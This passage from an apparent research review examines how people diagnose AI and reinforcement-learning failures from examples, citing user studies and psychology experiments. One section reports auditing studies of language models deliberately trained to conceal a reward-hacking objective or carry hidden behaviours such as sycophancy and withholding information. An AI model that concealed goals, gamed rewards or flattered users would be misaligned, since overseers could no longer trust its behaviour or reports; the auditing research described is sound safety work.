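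A smaller study, *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), applied the procedure to whole games instead of single decisions. It asked ten people to rank six deliberately altered agents that played a generalised form of noughts and crosses. The participants ranked the agents well overall, but they needed more detailed explanations to rank agents that differed only slightly. This study also had no comparison group working without the procedure.

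### Behaviour from unfamiliar starting points

A policy may look sound because every clip shows it in the places where it was trained. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) tried to solve this by pausing the agent at a random moment in its run and using a second policy to steer it somewhere it would not normally go. The original policy then took over again, and viewers watched what it did. Steering the agent to the new starting point guarantees that it can reach that point, which would not be certain if the experimenters placed it there.

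The experiment used a grid of connected rooms where an agent had to reach a goal. The agent had learned from starts in the top-left room and did badly from the top-right one. Online workers in the United States watched ten clips of the agent, all from runs that started in the top-left room. Some workers saw random runs, some saw the moments when the agent was most certain what to do, and some saw runs with a detour. They then answered questions about starts in the top-right room.

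One question showed three possible continuations of a run and asked which was the agent's. One wrong option came from a policy that always succeeded, and the other from a policy that failed in a visibly different way. To answer reliably, a viewer had to know both that the agent failed and how. People who had seen the detours did better than the other groups, but they chose correctly only about 36 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from guessing.

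The other question was whether the agent would succeed or fail from a given position, which is closer to telling a faulty agent from a sound one. The detour clips did not affect the answers.

This weakens the case for failure examples, because the detour clips, unlike Olson and colleagues' pictures, showed what the agent actually did and how it turned out. Poor coverage probably doesn't explain the result, since Frost and colleagues hand-coded the second policy to spread the starting points evenly over every place the agent could reach. But the viewers were members of the public with only ten clips to learn from, and developers might have done better.

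### Knowing that there is a fault to find

Frost and colleagues asked a neutral question, whether the agent would succeed or fail. In the other fault-finding studies, participants knew more beforehand. Olson and colleagues' participants knew that exactly one of two agents was broken, Wu and colleagues' developers knew they were looking for abnormal decisions, and Khanna and colleagues' participants knew the agent would lose. In one task in *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Avni and Amir (2023) told people what the fault was and asked only what triggered it.

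These warnings are fairly realistic for a developer who starts from a crash, because that developer also knows that something is wrong. They are much less realistic for someone deciding whether to release a car that has not crashed yet.

Signal detection theory, the standard model of such judgements, gives a rough idea of how much the warning helps. Let d′ be how different a faulty and a sound agent look to the viewer, measured against the viewer's own uncertainty, and let Φ be the cumulative normal distribution. Then:

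Share correct when choosing between two agents = Φ(d′ / √2)

Share correct when judging one agent alone = Φ(d′ / 2)

The second formula assumes that the viewer does not favour either answer. In the best result from Olson and colleagues, viewers were right 90 per cent of the time with a pair of agents, which implies a d′ of about 1.8. A viewer with that d′ would be right about 82 per cent of the time with a single agent.

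Suppose a developer reviews 100 policies, of which five are faulty. At 82 per cent accuracy, the developer would flag about four of the five faulty policies, but also about 17 of the 95 sound ones. Only about one in five of the flagged policies would be faulty. A developer who flagged policies less readily would raise fewer false alarms but miss more faults.

The 18 per cent false-alarm rate in this example comes from the model, because none of these fault-finding experiments showed people a sound agent on its own and asked whether anything was wrong with it. The closest evidence comes from the Frogger study, where viewers who had not been warned of any defect underrated the well-tuned agent after seeing clips of the agents' worst moments.

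## Working out why a policy failed

Explaining a fault is usually harder than noticing it. Olson and colleagues' participants mainly had to say which of two agents was broken. Someone repairing a policy also needs to know why it acted as it did, and a recording is rarely enough to establish that.

### Three causes, one crash

Take the car that hits a slow lorry because it starts to brake at 8 metres when it needs 10. At least three different causes could produce exactly the same clip:

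- The reward function gave so much weight to speed that training favoured late braking.
- The policy learned to brake at a safe 13 metres, but a faulty sensor reports every gap as 5 metres longer than it is.
- Slow vehicles in the training traffic always pulled aside in time, so the policy never had to learn to brake early.

Depending on why a driving policy crashed, the fix might be new reward weights, a new sensor or different training traffic. If all three explanations predict the crash equally well, the crash is not evidence for one over the others. The developer needs another observation that would differ depending on which explanation is right. For instance, feeding the policy correct distances in a simulator would prevent the crash only if the sensor was to blame.

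Even the narrower question of which action caused the crash can have several right answers. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give a formal definition for teams of language-model agents that take turns working on a task. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned failure into success. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let τ′ be the same run with agent i's mistake at step t corrected. Then:

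Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0, and otherwise Δ(i, t) = 0

A mistake is decisive when Δ is 1. If a run contains several decisive mistakes, Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest.

Now suppose the car makes one decision a second while closing on the lorry at 10 metres per second, so the gap is 48, 38, 28, 18 and 8 metres at its last five decisions. It carries on at the first four and brakes at the fifth. Replacing any one of the first four decisions with a second of braking, and leaving the rest unchanged, would avoid the collision. But carrying on was still sensible at 48 metres, so the definition is useful only once someone has judged which decisions were mistakes. Gajcin and Dusparic's program ACTER, which searches for ways to avoid a failure, is designed to favour changes to recent actions because people tend to do the same when they imagine how events could have gone differently.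 It would tend to pick the decision at 18 metres. Neither answer includes the braking distance the policy has learned, or the reward or sensor behind it.

How far back to look depends on the task. ACTER searched five actions back in the motorway task and ten in the tomato plant task. Gajcin and Dusparic note that the search might have to go back months or even years for a medical treatment.

### Sixty people and ten crashes

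ACTER starts with altered versions of the action sequence that led to a crash. It combines and mutates them over several generations, keeping only those that avoid the crash when replayed. Among these it favours sequences that change few actions, change them late, and still work if the other traffic behaves differently. On the motorway it found an average of 2.36 such sequences per crash.

To test whether this helps people, Gajcin and Dusparic recruited 60 participants online from English-speaking countries and split them into two groups. Everyone studied ten crashes with explanations generated by ACTER. One group saw how to avoid each crash, including what the car should have done instead. The other group saw the same kind of explanation without the solution, so they learned only which past action to change.

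Participants then saw ten new crashes without any explanation. They had to say which action to change and how to prevent the crash. A display error spoiled one question, leaving nine.

| | Saw full solutions | Saw only the responsible action |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the right action | 42.59% | 42.22% |
| Corrected the failure | 17.03% | 18.5% |

The percentages are consistent with two groups of 30 people. If so, the first row shows almost no difference, with 115 right answers in one group and 114 in the other, out of 270 each. But with samples of this size, the study could have missed a real difference of about eight percentage points in either direction, and perhaps a larger one, since each person answered nine questions. The study rules out a large benefit from seeing the solutions, but not a modest one.

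The study also can't show what the crashes alone taught people, because every group received explanations. If participants were choosing among the last five actions, guessing would have been right 20 per cent of the time. They did better than that, so they clearly knew something. They may have learned it from the ten crashes or the marked actions, or already known it from their experience of traffic.

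The test was also unusually simple because each crash could be avoided in only one way, whereas developers often face crashes that could be avoided in several. Gajcin and Dusparic suspect that the task was still too complex for non-experts, who had to follow a chain of events instead of judging a single picture. They hope to repeat the study with people who know reinforcement learning.

### More confident, no more accurate

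Participants who had seen full solutions rated the explanations as more useful, detailed and actionable. They also reported gaining more confidence in their understanding of the agent from the explanations, but they diagnosed new crashes no better than the other group. Gajcin and Dusparic call this worrying and compare it with earlier research in which counterfactual explanations of an AI system's predictions gave people false confidence.

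The evidence that confidence rose is weaker than the word "significant" suggests. The p-value was 0.034 on what appears to be a one-tailed test, which checks only for a difference in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would roughly double it, to about 0.07. Confidence was also one of eight ratings that Gajcin and Dusparic compared. Still, the full solutions were rated better on all eight, so people probably did prefer those explanations.

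In a larger experiment, reported in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different reward functions. One earned points for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for staying alive. The fourth lost points for every moment it survived, so its best strategy was to die quickly. A hundred members of the public saw explanations of the agents' decisions and chose which of the four goals each agent was pursuing, so guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

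| What participants saw | Chose the right goal |
|---|---|
| A clip of the agent acting from a similar position during training | 53.0% |
| A chart and text forecasting its rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| A sentence describing its next action | 28.7% |
| A picture highlighting what most influenced its next action | 22.5% |

Concrete recordings did much better than the more abstract explanations, but people who watched them still often misidentified the agent's goal. For the agent whose goal was to eat dots, slightly more answers named energy pills and ghosts than dots. For the agent whose goal was to die, 45 of about 100 answers were right, 28 named energy pills and ghosts, and 21 named survival. A developer who thought the goal was survival would try to teach the agent to avoid ghosts, when the fault lay in the reward.

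Participants were generally overconfident. Their more confident answers were more often right with the clips, but more often wrong with the sentence about the next action. Their ratings of how easy an explanation made the task, and how well they understood it, did not correlate with their accuracy for any of the four kinds of explanation. A developer's feeling that an explanation makes sense is therefore poor evidence that it is correct.

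### What the agent expected to see

The best results for finding causes come from *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained each agent in a virtual kitchen with a fixed layout to make coffee from made-up recipes, with ingredients such as lava. They then removed, moved or blocked an object, which made the agent fail or take an inefficient route. Participants had to work out what had changed.

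Some agents learn a world model, which predicts the result of a given action. Singh and colleagues added a reverse world model, which works backwards from an outcome to the situation before it. A user names the action the agent should have taken, and the ordinary model predicts where that action would have led. From that prediction, the reverse model generates a picture of the situation in which the agent would have chosen that action. If someone had moved the stove, for example, the picture might show it in its old place.

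Seventy people took part. The 33 in the control group saw a video of the failure and four snapshots from it, one from the moment the agent went wrong and three from random moments. The 37 in the treatment group saw the same material with a generated picture beside each snapshot. Participants answered by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random answer had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

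| What had changed | Video and snapshots only | With generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| An object the recipe didn't need was removed | 3.03% | 27.03% |
| A needed object was moved | 33.33% | 86.49% |
| A needed object was obstructed | 27.27% | 62.16% |
| A needed object was removed | 42.42% | 83.78% |
| All four scenarios | 26.52% | 64.86% |

Unlike the motorway study, this one shows how much people learn from a failure alone. The control group was right about four times as often as it would have been by guessing, which is useful, but nearly three-quarters of its answers were still wrong.

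The first scenario is the most revealing, because only one of 33 people solved it from the recording. Someone working from the recipe has no reason to suspect an object the recipe doesn't use, but the agent had trained in only one kitchen, and its behaviour had come to depend on that object. This difficulty is general to learned policies, because people look for explanations that make sense for the task, and a policy may depend on something irrelevant to it.

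The generated pictures more than doubled the overall success rate, but they also showed people what the agent expected the kitchen to look like, which the control group never saw. Participants could find the answer by spotting the difference. A clip of the same agent succeeding in the original kitchen might have worked as well and would be much easier to produce, but Singh and colleagues didn't test that.

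Their participants also only had to find a limited kind of cause. Moving the stove back would be a plausible repair, since the agent would then finish that recipe. But the root cause is that the agent had trained in only one layout, so the next rearrangement could make it fail again. Singh and colleagues intend the method for users who can't retrain the agent. Moving the stove may be the best repair available to them, but a developer has other options, such as retraining.

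People who saw the pictures were more satisfied, reported less mental effort and took no longer. They also expressed more trust in the system, even though they had watched the agents do badly in all four scenarios. Their accuracy rose too, whereas in the motorway study only people's opinion of the explanations improved. One likely reason is that the kitchen participants could see the explanation while they answered, and the motorway participants had to apply what they had learned to new crashes, which people may be unable to do even when an explanation has made one failure clear.

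### Testing the first guess

In both of those studies, the researchers decided what people saw. ASQ-IT, built by Amitai and colleagues, lets users search for clips themselves. They choose from menus how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between, for example that the car starts in lane 1 behind another vehicle and finishes in lane 4. ASQ-IT then shows up to four matching clips from a library of recorded runs.

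For the main test, Amitai and colleagues combined two policies. The first drove the car normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen. The second then took over and tried to hit other cars. Participants, 13 graduate students who had taken at least one course in AI or machine learning, had to find this trigger. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five used a fixed set of 40 clips chosen by a variant of HIGHLIGHTS.

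After a warm-up task with another agent, all participants watched the same two clips of the fault. The researchers told them that the car was trying to collide with others and asked what might trigger this. Participants then tested their ideas with their own system and gave one final answer.

| Number who named the exact trigger | Fixed clips (5 people) | Querying (8 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Among their first hypotheses | 4 | 2 |
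| As their final answer | 1 | 4 |

The fixed-clip group did start better, but it's hard to credit their system with much of that. Both groups had seen the same two clips of this agent by then, so the systems could have influenced them only through the warm-up. The fixed-clip group also proposed more hypotheses, an average of 1.8 each compared with 1.25, which gave them more chances to include the right one. Only one person in each group received full marks at this stage. Amitai and colleagues say the sample is too small to analyse the difference, and Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.10.

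After testing, six of the eight people who could query the agent revised their hypotheses, and four of those six improved their scores. Nobody in the querying group ended with a lower score than they started with. The fixed-clip group mostly got worse at the same stage. Three of the four people in that group who had thought of the right trigger abandoned it for a broader answer that was only partly right.

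One student who could query for clips suspected the right trigger from the start and searched for clips that matched it. The student then searched for clips in which the car was above another car, without specifying a lane, and tested whether being in lane 2 was enough by itself. Another student first thought the car was trying to catch up with faster traffic, and found the right answer after nine queries and 72 clips.

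People given fixed clips watched more on average than the querying group, 47 compared with 30, but they couldn't ask for the clip that would prove them wrong. One participant said that even 100 videos would not help "because I need to refute". HIGHLIGHTS tended to pick moments close to a crash, which didn't always include the trigger.

Amitai and colleagues describe a clear advantage for querying, but the final answers don't support so strong a claim. Four of eight participants were right with querying and one of five without it, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than half the time. The case for querying rests more on how people's answers changed and on the interviews. Even with querying, one participant became more confident in an answer that was only partly correct.

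The task also suited the tool. The tool's menus described lanes and the positions of other cars, and the researchers had defined the trigger in the same terms. The menus didn't include speed or the distance between cars, which people had asked for in a separate usability study and which a developer would have needed to understand late braking.

### Hidden objectives in language models

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a particular problem, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a language model they had trained to have an objective and conceal it. The objective was connected with reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways the designers didn't intend. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

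The teams had to find something that training had put into the model, which is much nearer to a root cause than the action or missing stove that participants had to identify in the motorway and kitchen tasks. Their success shows that people can sometimes do this. But the exercise involved only one model and four teams, and the tally doesn't show how much the teams learned from transcripts of the model's behaviour.

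Researchers have since replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can play the same game many times without remembering the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent built in 2025 solved the Marks game 13 per cent of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent. The agents depended heavily on a search of the model's training data and on interpretability tools, which examine activity inside the network. Anthropic warns that the agents sometimes struggle in ways that people would not, so these tools may have mattered less to the human teams.

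*AuditBench* comes closer to testing the transcripts themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and gave an AI investigator up to ten guesses to identify each model's behaviour. When the investigator could only hold ordinary conversations with a model, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. When it could also read 50 transcripts and their summaries, it succeeded slightly less often, in 30.9 per cent of runs. A separate program had selected those transcripts from 106 test conversations because they looked the most concerning or bizarre.

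The average hides large effects in both directions. Some models deferred to users who were wrong, and the investigator identified this in 41 of 64 runs with the transcripts, compared with 17 without them. Other models withheld information that might lead to harm to animals, and the investigator identified this in only 37 of 64 runs with the transcripts, compared with 60 without them.

Investigators that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those without the transcripts. Half of the investigators with summaries used those questions to pursue ideas from them, such as self-preservation, which investigators without the transcripts almost never raised. Most of the test conversations involved opportunities for serious sabotage, so the selected transcripts drew attention to dangers that had little to do with many of the planted behaviours.

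Investigators sometimes misdiagnosed a model even when the transcript contained the right evidence. One model grew peppier as a conversation went on, and the summaries described this directly, but the investigators mistook it for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis but hard to come up with the right hypothesis.

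A plain description may sometimes provide most of the benefit of examples. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave AI auditors transcripts of a model's past behaviour and measured how well they could then provoke reward hacking in coding tasks. The transcripts raised the score in all four pairings of auditor and model, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. But a short abstract describing the benchmark the transcripts came from was enough to produce most of the increase. For two other kinds of bad behaviour, transcripts made no consistent difference. This is only indirect evidence about diagnosis, because the auditors had to provoke the behaviour rather than explain it.

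All of these models had planted problems. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results can vary a good deal with how the researchers trained the behaviour into the model. It is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours help as much with ones that arise naturally.

### How experts fare

Most of the people in these experiments were not developers. The motorway, kitchen and Ms. Pac-Man studies recruited through an online platform, and the ASQ-IT study had only 13 students. These studies therefore don't show that professionals can't diagnose a policy from its failures, especially professionals who know how they trained it.

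Zhang and colleagues studied a related task. They asked three experts in AI agents to read logs of teams of language-model agents failing at tasks, and to name the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive mistake. The experts spent about 84 hours in total on 184 cases, or 27 minutes per case. If an agent had failed to find something on the web, the expert had to visit the pages to check whether the information was there. Several agents often made mistakes in the same run, so the experts had to decide which mistake was the most serious. They were unsure of between 15 and 30 per cent of their answers.

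*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a later collection of failures, relied on experts with at least a year's experience of building and debugging such systems. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, their first, independent judgements scored 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on the step where the failure began. Experience evidently helps, but it doesn't make the cause obvious, and these experts only had to find the step that went wrong, not explain what in the agent's training led to it. In both projects the experts discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus, which a developer working alone can't do.

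## Judging how widely a system fails from one striking case

A developer who has found a likely cause still has to judge how far the fault extends. If the motorway car hit a lorry at the junction because it brakes late, it may crash only at that junction, or behind slow vehicles anywhere. How strongly the crash supports either possibility depends on how the developer came to see it, but people watching a clip are more likely to go by the impression it leaves than to work this out. Psychologists have long studied such impressions, mostly in experiments on opinions about other people.

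### A welfare recipient and a prison guard

Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett (1980), in *Insensitivity to Sample Bias*, asked people to read a magazine article about a woman who had been on welfare for many years. They told some readers that this was a normal length of time for recipients her age, and others that it was far longer than normal. The article made readers think less of welfare recipients in general. According to Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes*, which describes the experiment for students, this happened whether or not readers thought the woman was typical.

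In a second experiment, people watched a filmed interview with a man introduced as a prison guard, who came across as humane in one version and harsh in the other. The researchers told some viewers that he was typical of guards and others that he was not. Viewers who saw the humane version thought better of prison guards in general than those who saw the harsh one, even when they had been told he was not typical.

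The second experiment is more convincing. In the first, the information about the woman concerned how long she had been on welfare, so a reader could accept that her stay was unusually long and still think she was typical in other ways. Drawing conclusions about guards from a man you know to be unlike them is harder to defend.

A developer is in much the same position when a crash clip comes from a program that spent all night looking for crashes. The developer may know that the clip is unrepresentative and still think that the car is dangerous. However, every crash of the motorway car comes from the same policy, whereas prison guards are separate people, so it is more reasonable to generalise from one crash to another than from one guard to another. How much more reasonable depends on how consistently the policy behaves in situations that look alike to people, and learned policies can be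 surprisingly inconsistent there.

### Whether the drama matters

Vividness may not explain Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett's results, even though a long article about one woman's life is more gripping than a table of figures. Experiments that test the effect of vividness keep the facts the same and change only the presentation, for instance by adding photographs or using more concrete language. Taylor and Thompson reviewed such experiments in *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* (1982) and found little evidence that vivid presentation changed people's judgements. Kisielius and Sternthal described much the same situation in *Examining the Vividness Controversy* (1986). Vividness often had no effect, and when it did, it could make people's opinions either more or less favourable.

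Taylor and Thompson found that case histories tended to influence people more than statistics. But a case history and a statistic contain different information, so this comparison can't show that vividness is responsible. People may underuse statistics regardless of how vivid the alternative is.

Replacing a dramatic video of a crash with a plain log of the same crash may do little to improve a developer's judgement, because both leave out how many safe runs the car completed and how someone chose this crash from the others.

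Case histories don't always have an advantage over statistics either. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 61 papers that compared the persuasiveness of anecdotes and statistics. Anecdotes were more persuasive when people were emotionally engaged, for example because the issue involved a severe threat, concerned health or affected them personally. Statistics were more persuasive when the threat was mild or the issue affected other people.

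On this evidence, a clip of a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is more likely to outweigh the failure rate in a developer's judgement than a clip of a simulated tomato plant dying. The same developer might overreact to the first clip and pay too little attention to the second. However, Freling and colleagues analysed what persuades people, not whether they reach the right conclusion, and an anecdote that persuades someone of a real danger has not misled them.

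Ignoring how cases were selected is a separate problem from being swayed by vivid ones. A developer can make this mistake with a dull log file by treating crashes found in a deliberate search as a random sample. Making the cases less vivid would not help. Recording where each case came from might, although Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett's results suggest that people don't always use such information when they have it.

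### How looking for a reason hides exceptions

Developers who are debugging watch a failure in order to explain it, a pressure that Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett did not study. In *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder tested whether trying to explain leads people to see patterns as more general than they are.

In their first experiment, 240 people sorted ten imaginary vehicles into two categories, Dax and Kez. Each vehicle had its own colour, so people could learn the categories by memorising ten colours. The categories also followed a pattern. Vehicles in one category suited cold climates and had features such as treads or heavy insulation, while those in the other suited hot climates. For half the participants, this pattern always held. For the rest, two of the ten vehicles broke it in every round, and the exceptions changed from round to round.

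Participants guessed the category of each vehicle, saw the right answer and then had seven seconds to study it. Half had to explain aloud why the vehicle might belong to its category, while the others said aloud whatever they were thinking. Everyone continued until they had sorted all ten vehicles correctly in one round or had completed 15 rounds.

When the pattern had exceptions, 52 per cent of the people who explained never managed a perfect round, compared with 25 per cent of those who only thought aloud. When the pattern always held, the explainers learned slightly faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. Tests afterwards helped to explain the errors, because they showed that the explainers had learned more about the features connected with climate and less about the colours, which would have given them the right answer every time.

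In the second experiment, 164 participants learned which of ten individuals often gave to charity. Age and personality each predicted the answer, either perfectly or with two exceptions. Half the participants explained each individual's behaviour as they studied it, and the others knew they would have to explain it later. When the patterns had exceptions, explaining while studying led participants to make more mistakes, especially about the individuals who broke the patterns. This continued into the fifth and last round, after they had seen the right answers repeatedly.

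Williams and colleagues conclude that explaining makes people look for broad patterns at the expense of individual details. There is fairly good evidence that explaining harms learning when patterns are unreliable, since the harm appeared with two kinds of material and two comparison groups. The evidence that this harm falls mainly on exceptions is less secure. In the second experiment, explainers also made somewhat more mistakes on people who fitted the patterns, and the difference between this effect and the effect on exceptions narrowly missed statistical significance.

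Suppose a developer has ten crash clips, and eight of them show the car running into a slow vehicle. "The car brakes late" is a satisfying explanation for most of the clips. A developer eager to explain the crashes may stretch it to cover the other two, perhaps by deciding that braking sooner would have prevented a sideswipe. Someone who only described each clip might notice that two of them were different.

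Asking why a system failed can still help developers. The after-action review procedure also made people explain an agent's decisions, and it helped them find more bugs. But they reported each problem separately and did not have to find one rule that covered everything, whereas Williams and colleagues' participants could try to find such a rule. Williams and colleagues also point out that ignoring exceptions can be useful when the observations are noisy. If a sensor glitch caused one of the ten crashes, a developer who insisted on an explanation of late braking that covered all ten would be worse off.

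### What one answer suggests about the next

The closest thing to Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett's question for AI systems is how one right or wrong answer changes what people expect of a language model elsewhere. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this relationship the human generalisation function, and write it as:

b(x | x′, f)

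Here f is the model, x′ is a question whose answer the person has seen, and x is one whose answer they have not seen. The function b gives the person's belief that the model will get x right.

Vafa and colleagues showed online participants a question and asked how likely an unnamed language model was to answer it correctly. Participants then saw the model's answer to a different question and were asked to reconsider. The questions came from 79 tasks, ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their minds, so the researchers used a program to find pairs that were more likely to produce a change. They collected 18,972 examples.

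BERT, a small language model trained on most of these examples, predicted reasonably well when people would change their minds. Given one pair of questions that changed people's beliefs and one pair that didn't, it ranked them correctly about 81 per cent of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then applied it to 10,000 random pairs of questions. On average, it predicted a 46 per cent chance that people would revise their beliefs after a wrong answer and a 32 per cent chance after a right one. In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to change what people expected on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to.

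These figures show that failures change people's minds more often than successes do, but not that people overreact to failures. They measure how likely people are to change their minds at all, not by how much, and a wrong answer may be more informative than a right one. The percentages are also probably higher than they would be in everyday use, since BERT was trained on a survey that deliberately included many pairs likely to change people's minds.

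A better test is whether people's expectations were correct. Vafa and colleagues compared BERT's estimates of those expectations with the answers of eight language models, using a score that could give extra weight to the questions a model got wrong. With equal weights, people's expectations fitted GPT-4 best (0.569) and Alpaca worst (0.466). With weights suited to a cautious user, who relies on a model only when at least 99 per cent sure it is right, GPT-4 had the lowest score (0.379) and Alpaca the highest (0.392).

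Vafa and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models can give people false confidence. But the reversal is small. At the cautious setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the answers that turned out to be wrong. People gave those answers a little over a 60 per cent chance of being right for both the best and worst models, a difference of only a percentage point or two. The comparison also uses 500 sampled pairs of questions and models that are long out of date.

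People's clearest individual mistakes came after a model succeeded. Llama-2, another of the models, correctly tracked which positions some footballers were playing, and people became more confident that it would solve a second puzzle worded almost identically, but it got that one wrong. A developer who watches the motorway car brake safely behind one lorry could likewise become too confident that it will brake safely behind the next.

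### Easy for people, hard for the machine

People who see a chatbot misspell a simple word may decide that it can't be trusted with anything, because a person who couldn't spell that word would struggle with most written work. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) calls this human projection, the assumption that whatever is difficult for humans is also difficult for an AI system.

They express the idea with a simple formula, in which λ is a number from 0 to 1:

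perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

The person judges the AI on its own terms if λ is 0 and treats it as a human if λ is 1. The rest of the model describes how people normally judge one another's ability. A failure on an easy task is strong evidence of low ability, while a failure on a hard task is weak evidence because capable people fail hard tasks too.

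The table uses invented numbers to show how this reasoning goes wrong. The two students find some questions easier than others, and the two AI systems fail equally often on both kinds of question.

| | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Strong student fails | 2% | 60% |
| Weak student fails | 20% | 90% |
| Odds that a student who failed is the weak one | 10 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Good AI system fails | 18% | 18% |
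| Poor AI system fails | 36% | 36% |
| Odds that a system that failed is the poor one | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

If the strong and weak candidates were equally likely beforehand, someone who judges the AI system like a student would be about 91 per cent sure that it was the weak one after it failed an easy question, when 67 per cent would be right. After it failed a hard question, the same person would be only 60 per cent sure, which is too low.

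ChatGPT 3.5 behaved rather like the systems in the table when Dreyfuss and Raux gave it 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests in August 2023. It got 82 per cent right, compared with 67 per cent for the average adult in their sample. How hard people found a problem barely predicted whether ChatGPT would solve it. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, a pattern none of the human test-takers showed.

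Other participants predicted the answers of either ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person. For every ten percentage points harder a problem was for humans, they expected the person to do 6.5 points worse and ChatGPT to do 3.2 points worse, though they should have expected almost no change for ChatGPT. Participants therefore treated ChatGPT as partly human. As the theory predicts, they also lost more confidence in it after it failed on an easy problem than after it failed on a hard one.

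Even repeated feedback did not lead everyone to the best policy. In another experiment, people chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or an AI system, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. Humans did better on the easy half of the problems (78 per cent compared with 66) and the AI did much better on the hard half (66 per cent compared with 23), so the best policy was to use humans for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. After all 60 rounds, only 55 per cent of participants chose this policy when the system had a name and appeared to type its answers, compared with 73 per cent when the researchers presented it as a plain black box. The groups were small (59 and 58 people), but the result suggests that a human-like presentation encourages people to judge an AI system by human standards.

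Dreyfuss and Raux also tested projection outside mathematics, with a chatbot called Dewey that answers questions about parenting. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where to fit a car seat and an answer about the best brand of baby food are both useless, but the second seems much stranger. Parents who saw the stranger mistakes lowered their expectations of Dewey by 80 per cent more than the others did. They were also less likely to ask for a link to it (39 per cent, compared with 49 per cent).

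Both groups judged the same chatbot, Dewey, and other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless. Dewey gave very useful answers most of the time, so the parents who saw the stranger mistakes were probably too harsh. Whether people later went on to use Dewey was consistent with this, but that measure is based on very few people, roughly 6 in one group and 15 in the other.

Despite these results, a bizarre failure is still worth investigating. It may be much more useful than an ordinary failure for finding out why a system fails, because it rules out explanations that would make sense for a human, even if it is no better as evidence of how often the system fails. Failing at a task people find easy can also matter as much as it appears to. Braking behind a slow lorry in clear daylight is easy for people, and a motorway car has to do it on nearly every trip. If the car can't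 do it reliably, it will crash often, whatever its other abilities, but this doesn't mean it must also be bad at changing lanes.

People seem prone to that mistake too. Experiments reported in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI system's different abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) modelled how people predict an AI's image classifications. Their model assumes that people expect the AI to classify a picture as they would themselves, unless an explanation suggests otherwise, and its predictions closely matched participants' guesses.

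ChatGPT 3.5 is now several generations old, and Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim that every AI system's errors are unrelated to how hard people find a task. Judging a system by human standards will work better when the two are related. A developer can check whether they are by testing the policy on situations that people have rated from easy to hard and seeing whether it fails more often on the harder ones.

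### Guessing the pattern behind a group of errors

Developers often have more than one failure to look at, and a group of similar ones seems likely to give a better idea of how far a fault extends. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with a system that detects objects in photographs. The system doesn't choose actions, so it isn't a policy, but working out where it fails is much the same task.

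Slice discovery algorithms sort a system's errors into groups of images that seem to have something in common. A developer might notice that most of the images in one group show stop signs in snow, and decide that the system can't recognise stop signs in snowy weather. The company could then send cars out to photograph more snow. If the guess is wrong, the effort is wasted, and retraining on the new images could make the system worse elsewhere.

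Johnson and colleagues showed 15 people groups of images from two leading algorithms, DOMINO and PLANESPOT, as well as random selections of images that the system had got wrong. For each group, participants described the kind of picture on which they thought the system did badly. This produced 180 guesses. The researchers checked each one by finding other pictures that matched the description and measuring the following gap:

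gap = accuracy on all pictures of the object − accuracy on pictures matching the guess

A guess counted as correct if the gap was larger than a chosen threshold, such as 20 percentage points.

People guessed correctly more often with groups from the algorithms than with random errors, but they still made wrong guesses with both algorithms. A guess that fitted more of the pictures in a group was no more likely to be right, and people often reached different conclusions from the same group. The study had only 15 participants, so it could have missed a weak link between how well a guess fitted and whether it was right. Even so, a developer shouldn't treat "nearly all of these failures have snow in them" as confirmation that a guess about snow is right.

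The reason is that a group of failures doesn't show how often the same feature appears in successes. For the motorway car, the relationship is:

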